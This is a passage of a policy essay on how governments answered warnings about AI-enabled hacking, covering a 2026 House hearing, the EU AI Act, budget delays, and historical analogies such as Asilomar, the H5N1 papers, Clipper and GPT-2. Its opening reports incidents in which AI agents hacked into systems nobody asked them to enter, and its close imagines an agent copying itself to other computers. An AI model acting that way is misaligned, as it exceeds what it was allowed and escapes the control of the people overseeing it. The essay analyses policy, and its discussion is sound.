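At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, members of both parties agreed that the government had done too little about AI agents that hack. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Democrats wanted new security duties for AI companies and promised investigations starting in January. Republicans and industry groups replied that officials weren't using existing laws.

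Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. He cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and laws on fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue AI companies for deceptive practices. He also argued that these incidents result from human decisions, since people design the test environments and start the runs, and that the law can require these people to take reasonable care.

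The Republicans' argument is stronger for misuse than for the incidents that prompted the hearing. A criminal who tells a model to break into a bank intends the break-in, and the hacking law covers that. But the law requires a specific intent to enter a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Even willing prosecutors would have trouble finding a guilty person. Civil claims for negligence might succeed, but only if a victim finds out about the breach and can afford to sue.

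Some Republicans also support penalties for AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined two Democrats in outlining a SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.

Burlison also warned that a regulation could take two or three years to write and be out of date when it took effect. CISA's record supports him on the timing. Congress ordered a rule on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the agency was still finalising it in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But slow rulemaking is also a reason to start early. A legislator who asks for existing laws to be enforced commits to very little unless he also votes to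 fund the investigators.

### A binding rule in Europe

The European Union has turned stated concerns about AI into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The act's preamble lists leaks, unauthorised release and theft of models among the risks this protection should consider. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

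Kingdon's theory explains the timing well. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. When ChatGPT drew attention to general-purpose models, legislators already had a bill they could add rules to. They did so despite organised opposition, including from France, Germany and Italy, which argued in late 2023 for self-regulation through codes of conduct.

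Passing a law is only one step toward action. The duties on these models applied from August 2025, but the 2024 text allowed the Commission to fine their developers only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses that power. The act also requires an "adequate" level of security, a word that companies and regulators can interpret very differently.

### Why action falls short of the words

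Budget cycles explain some of the delay. The administration published its fiscal 2027 request on 3 April 2026, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos. By June, NIST officials were working on the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. An official convinced by Mythos in April could therefore wait 18 months for new money through the normal process. But governments can choose to move faster. Britain found £120 million within months of the summer's incidents, and CISA could start hiring without a new budget because it had hundreds of funded vacancies.

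Congress funds CAISI and BIS through one spending bill and CISA through another, so no single subcommittee has to decide whether a dollar would do more for testing, export controls or network defence. Toma and Bell found that officials judge impact better when they see two programmes together, which suggests that this separation makes impact harder to judge. The separation also exposes AI security to unrelated disputes. A dispute over immigration enforcement shut down CISA's parent department from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

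CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Governments also depend on the companies they test. AISI says some of its senior staff previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where much of the expertise is. Britain's £165 million biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies' contribution could be worth more than the government's. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, though there is no direct evidence that this has softened any findings. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, so dependence explains testers' weak powers better than their small budgets.

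Voters' other worries may draw legislators away from AI. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied state laws from 2018 to 2022 and found that states were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment and inflation were rising. They think lawmakers feared looking inattentive to jobs. This is a correlation from a period when few voters thought about AI, and it may not hold after a midterm election in which opposition to AI featured prominently. Denford and colleagues found that some states lacked the money and staff to act, while others had the means but opposed regulation on principle. More funding would help only the states that lacked resources.

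Fear of losing to China has had more effect on where the money goes than on whether there is any. It is the usual argument against rules for American developers, and also the argument for funding BIS. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the bureau "the frontline" when he asked Congress for more agents, and said fines from their work would cover the cost. It is easier to justify funding an agency that can point to a foreign opponent and promise to pay for itself than one that helps rural hospitals update their software.

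None of these causes explains the largest change in the figures, the loss of a third of CISA's staff. The administration's stated reason, given in its budget summary, was that the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", a complaint about CISA's earlier work on misinformation. Officials who cut CISA for that reason may have cared about AI-assisted hacking but cared more about the misinformation dispute.

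## Comparisons: how warnings about earlier technologies fared

Warnings about some earlier technologies are old enough to judge, while it is too early to know which warnings about AI were right. People already use the earlier warnings as precedents, as the chairmen of the House committees did with Huawei and DJI. The six cases most similar to the AI debate are gene splicing, bird flu research, bioterrorism, cyberattack, encryption and GPT-2, an early language model.

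### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The first warnings came from the scientists themselves. Paul Berg of Stanford had spliced DNA from a monkey tumour virus, and a colleague worried that laboratory workers might be at risk if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg stopped that line of work. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

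About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fears of "human genetic engineering" were common in the press at the time, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate. The meeting focused on the much narrower problem of how to keep a dangerous organism from accidentally escaping a laboratory.

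That frame suited a technical remedy. The meeting's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. The participants admitted that their estimates were partly guesswork and expected to revise them.

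The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into guidelines in 1976. It paid for most of the research, so it could enforce them by withholding money. Congress considered stricter controls but passed none.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the Asilomar meeting without a documented hazard to public health. By his account, the people who had said there was no danger were right. He still considered the meeting a success, because the public trusted scientists who had drawn attention to the risks of their own work and made a personal sacrifice.

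The scientists' motives were mixed. The lawyer Alexander Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that he and his colleagues had warned them that others would step in if they didn't act. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks they accepted limits because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. He also reports that a few weeks before the meeting Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. AI companies that propose their own rules are more open to that suspicion, because their commercial interests are well known.

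One of critics' two main complaints about Asilomar is that scientists decided a public question among themselves. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this habit of self-regulation is the meeting's real legacy. Some evidence suggests that outsiders could have contributed more. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents, most without scientific training, whether to allow recombinant DNA research. The board allowed it with a few extra safeguards, and the city made those rules law in 1977.

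But including more people makes agreement harder. The 1975 meeting had one question and could settle it with a vote. The anniversary meeting Cobb attended in 2025 had 300 participants from six continents, who discussed topics from weapons to Indigenous rights. They produced 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of those present.

The other complaint is that Asilomar ignored weapons. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's campaign newsletter *spineless again*, says the organisers had to exclude military uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary safety controls. Berg replied that such uses were still far in the future, but they were closer than he thought. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg dates a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to the end of 1971 in his 2014 testimony to the House of Representatives,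 *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper from the US National Defense University, describes how the Soviet government built the programme around genetic engineering. According to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

The scientists took precautions against an accident that didn't happen, but didn't address deliberate misuse, which had already begun. They probably couldn't have done much about it, though. A voluntary code would not have stopped a secret state programme, and the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the meeting, had no inspections.

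### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

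The board voted unanimously that the journals should not print the papers in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a review of the field. NIH (2011) said the published papers should leave out details that "could enable replication of the experiments" by people who wanted to do harm. The board framed the risk as deliberate misuse, a framing that was missing at Asilomar. The board had no legal power over the journals, and the editors agreed to consider cuts only if the government found a way to give the full results to flu researchers who needed them.

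Four months later the government had not found one, as NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records. The board met again in March 2012 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

New facts account for part of the change. Fouchier had clarified that his altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. The board also heard that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the field. But NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that members disagreed about the same evidence. The majority thought that Fouchier's paper would not help anyone misuse the virus in the near term, while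 the minority thought it would help "immediately and directly" and doubted that health officials could use the data soon. Since the plan for limited sharing had also failed, we can't tell whether the members changed their minds about the danger or about what was practical.

The Dutch government then used export-control law to delay Fouchier's paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The government granted a licence soon afterwards, and *Science* published the paper that June.

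Nobody is known to have used either paper for an attack. This only weakly supports the majority, because biological attacks are so rare that there would probably have been none anyway. American policy has since moved towards the minority's position. In 2012 the government began to review risky experiments before paying for them, and it has rewritten the rules several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that President Trump ordered a replacement for the latest version in May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect. He set a deadline of 120 days, but the new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

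The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, or infect new hosts, if the consequences could be serious. It would probably rule out work like Fouchier's. It largely exempts research done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents. Officials will monitor AI's role in dangerous biology but not ban it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

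Rules tied to American funding also don't cover everyone. Scientists in Canada rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA and published their methods in 2018. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about the experiment, points out that it took place outside the United States. Limits on American open-weight models would likewise not cover models from other countries.

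### A novel on the president's desk

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a deranged scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus that makes its victims chew off their own lips and fingers. President Clinton read the novel, and in April 1998 he met scientists and Cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, says that the novel led to the meeting and that the briefing impressed Clinton.

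By that autumn the administration had requested $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local authorities, according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998). Donna Shalala, the health secretary, began her medical journal article *Bioterrorism* (1999) with the novel's plot and called the likelihood of an attack "entirely unknown". Her department was spending $158 million on preparations that year, and the president wanted to add $72 million, an increase of 46%.

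MIT Technology Review called this a bad way to make policy. The virologist C. J. Peters told the magazine there was "no way in hell" the novel's virus would work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried at least nine biological attacks in the early 1990s, and all failed. Ebola was killing about 25 people a year, and tuberculosis about 3 million. These death counts are a strong reason to spend more on tuberculosis, but they aren't enough to determine how much to spend on preparing for attacks, because the case for preparing is based on what might happen rather than on past deaths.

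Clinton had other influences besides the novel. Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Congress had passed a law the next year to prepare cities for chemical and biological attacks. The novel may have affected the president's interest and the timing of policy more than its direction.

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Health officials drew on the new stockpile for antibiotics. The attack was nothing like the one in Preston's novel, since anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and nobody had engineered the bacteria. Preston is said to have planned a story about anthrax at first and then chosen a less plausible virus. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. A National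 Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he was the sender.

An implausible novel therefore helped to win funding for antibiotics and trained doctors. The funding was useful because both help in many kinds of outbreak, whereas a defence designed against the novel's virus would have been wasted.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 1991, the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The best-known version of this warning came from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, who told business leaders in October 2012 that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" could derail trains, poison water supplies and black out much of the country. The Pearl Harbor comparison framed cyber risk as a surprise attack by a foreign enemy, which implied that defence and intelligence agencies should have a large part in the response.

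Some scholars thought officials' warnings about cyberattacks were threat inflation, meaning that they presented a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supported. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) cited Senator Carl Levin, who had compared the possible effects of cyberattacks with those of weapons of mass destruction. In the 2012 journal version, they likened such claims to the case for invading Iraq in 2003 and to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when officials greatly overestimated the Soviet air force. They also pointed to companies and agencies that stood to gain from higher spending, and asked for a better justification.

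Another critic, Sean Lawson of the University of Utah, had documented a growing use of doom scenarios in cybersecurity debates, according to *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog critical of technology regulation. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, countered that Brito and Watkins had asked a good question but reached the wrong conclusion.

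No cyberattack has matched Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died in one morning, but cyberattacks have done a lot of damage. In 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A month later NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

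The critics were right to doubt the scenario, but their doubts did not mean that the danger was small. Most of the harm has come from crime, spying and attacks that spread beyond their targets. Because this harm has built up over time, it has been easier to ignore than a single disaster.

WannaCry and NotPetya are also the closest precedents for the theft of a powerful model. Both attacks used a hacking tool that the NSA had built and then lost, and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted online in April 2017. The NSA had some of the best security in the world, so the episode supports RAND's doubts about whether companies can protect their model weights against the most capable states. It also supports the part of Anthropic's Mythos plan that gave defenders a head start. Microsoft had released a patch the month before the tool was posted, but many organisations had not installed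 it, which limited the benefit.

### Clipper and the code that got out

In the early 1990s the FBI and the NSA warned that criminals and terrorists would soon use unbreakable encryption, which would make court-approved wiretaps useless. They presented this as a law enforcement problem. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced its response, the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that encrypted calls but allowed the government to decrypt them. Two agencies each held half of a copy of each chip's unique key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

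The Clipper plan was voluntary, so criminals could use other encryption. It also had a technical flaw. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the key investigators should request. A 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, protected that block against tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one, usually in under an hour. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. Civil liberties groups and technology companies already opposed Clipper, few people bought it, and the administration had abandoned it by 1996.

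Export controls lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million keys a second would find the right one in about six days on average. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 128-bit key would take the same computer about 5 × 10^24 years. In 1995 a French researcher, working in his spare time with ordinary computers, broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days.

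Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for almost three years, then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, since the export controls did not apply to books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer edition to recreate the working program. American courts began to treat source code as protected speech, and foreign companies sold strong encryption products that American companies could not export. In January 2000 the government removed most of the export restrictions.

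Export controls on encryption failed because anyone with the file of a published program has the whole program and can copy it for free. To keep it from a foreign criminal, a government would have to stop every copy. The controls mostly burdened law-abiding exporters and their customers, some of them for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak "export" keys, which the sites' software still supported.

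The police were right that criminals would use strong encryption, and investigators still complain about it. But banks and online shops use it too, and few officials would now want to go back to a time without it.

In 1994 Congress did give the police much of what they wanted by requiring telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. The rule worked because it applied to a small number of licensed companies with equipment in known places. But it also created a security risk. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Government agencies then advised officials at risk to use encrypted messages.

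### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It declined to publish the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and called this a staged release. OpenAI borrowed the approach from computer security, where researchers often delay publishing a flaw until someone has fixed it. It aimed the warning more at other researchers than at governments, and governments did almost nothing in response.

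Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Calling a model too dangerous to publish was a good way to get press coverage, and withholding it prevented outsiders from checking the claim. The delay stopped few people for long. In August, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which took about $50,000 of computing to train. When OpenAI published the original, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In one of the studies it had encouraged, readers found the full model's articles only slightly more credible than those of the next largest version.

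OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong about this model, but argued that researchers would need a habit of caution before a dangerous one arrived. The nine months also produced research on detecting machine-written text. The harms OpenAI named did appear later, with better models. By late 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,000 websites publishing AI-written news with little human oversight.

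The effect of the GPT-2 episode on later warnings is harder to establish. People who oppose limits on open models often cite it as proof that companies exaggerate. Sceptics of the Mythos announcement could easily compare it to GPT-2, since Dario Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper. But Vance and Bessent took the Mythos warning seriously, so the GPT-2 episode can't have done lasting damage to the credibility of such warnings with every important policymaker. Nobody seems to have measured whether it made other officials more doubtful.

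Developers also continued to restrict or stage releases despite the mockery of GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own service, and Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short staged release.

Stability AI and its partners did not delay the release of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They published its weights in August 2022, and people soon adapted it to make fake sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for this harm. A staged release might only have postponed it, but would have given websites and the police some time to prepare.

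### False alarms, vivid stories and ready remedies

A warning that seems not to come true can damage the speaker's credibility, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 did among researchers. The Asilomar scientists were more clearly wrong about the danger than OpenAI was, but on Berg's account they came out with more public trust. They had stopped their own experiments, said openly that they were guessing and promised to relax the rules if the risks proved small. OpenAI also admitted uncertainty, but its caution brought it publicity, while the scientists' caution mostly delayed their work. An AI company that warns of a danger would probably lose less credibility by being wrong if it had given something up and said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

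Vivid stories attract attention, and *The Cobra Event* is the best evidence that they can also influence government spending. Panetta's speech told a vivid and more plausible story, but it did not persuade the Senate. The Senate had blocked a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure in August 2012, and it blocked the bill again in November, a month after he spoke. The outcomes probably differed because the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the security bill, whereas hardly anyone lobbies against a stockpile of antibiotics.

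A real attack led to more government action than the metaphor had. In May 2021 criminals forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. Drivers queued for petrol, and within three weeks the government had issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. This fits the research on focusing events, since the damage was visible and had an obvious cause. The agency responsible for pipelines also had the legal power to act already.

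Having a remedy ready helps. Asilomar ended with a graded scheme that NIH could turn into rules, while the bird flu board recommended limited sharing, which nobody had worked out how to do. The government's Clipper chip was the most developed of these remedies, with a design, a manufacturer and working chips, but it failed because its intended buyers didn't want it. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a proposal has to be acceptable as well as ready.

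The harm often took a different form from the one predicted. Bioterrorism came from an army laboratory, and the worst cyberattacks used an American weapon. Encryption is the exception, because criminals used it as the police had predicted. If warnings are more often right about the kind of danger than about the details, officials should prefer remedies that work in many scenarios. Installing software patches promptly and training doctors are useful whether or not AI turns out to be the attacker's main tool.

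### How analogies mislead

People usually choose a historical analogy after they know how the case turned out. Those who want to restrict Chinese models cite Huawei, while those who want to leave open models alone cite the Clipper chip or GPT-2. Both can be accurate about their own example. Even a fair-minded list is biased toward cases with dramatic outcomes, because people rarely write the history of warnings that officials handled quietly or ignored without consequence.

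Successful precautions also distort the record by making correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts give 100 warnings, of which 40 concern real dangers. Governments act on half of the real ones and half of the others, and acting always prevents the harm. Harm then follows only 20 of the warnings. Someone looking back would count 80 false alarms, when the true number was 60.

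One can sometimes tell the difference by relaxing the precaution and watching what happens. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA as scientists learned more, and exempted some experiments from review. The feared accidents still didn't happen, which is much better evidence of low risk than the safe years under strict rules. OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 was a similar test. But a government may not want to learn this way about a pathogen or a model that could do great harm, and nobody can reverse the test once a model's weights are public.

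Analogies mislead most when they ignore what it takes to copy the dangerous thing:

| | Engineered pathogen | Encryption program | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What publication gives away | Instructions, and sometimes not all of them | The finished program | The finished model, if the weights are public |
| Cost of making the first one | A laboratory and a skilled team | A few programmers' time | Often tens of millions of dollars or more for a leading model |
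| Cost of the next one | Skill, equipment and materials, unless it spreads by itself | Almost nothing | Almost nothing to copy, but many chips to serve large numbers of users |
| Where control can work | Research funding, DNA suppliers and laboratories | Hardly anywhere after publication | Before release, and afterwards through chips and hosting services |

Readers of Fouchier's paper still had to make the virus themselves, which is why experts could split twelve to six over how much it helped. Public model weights are more like PGP, which anyone could run without skill, so the history of encryption gives good reason to doubt that any government could withdraw them. It gives much less reason to doubt controls before release, because one determined programmer could write PGP, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model, and they need chips that governments can count.

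That advantage shrinks with time. Two students could reproduce GPT-2 after six months, and distillation makes newer models easier to imitate. An escaped pathogen, unlike any model so far, can also spread without anyone choosing to spread it. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned before Asilomar that accidents in biology are "self-replicating" (quoted in Cobb). A published model spreads only when people choose to download it. An AI agent that could copy itself to other computers would make the comparison with pathogens closer and the one with encryption less useful.
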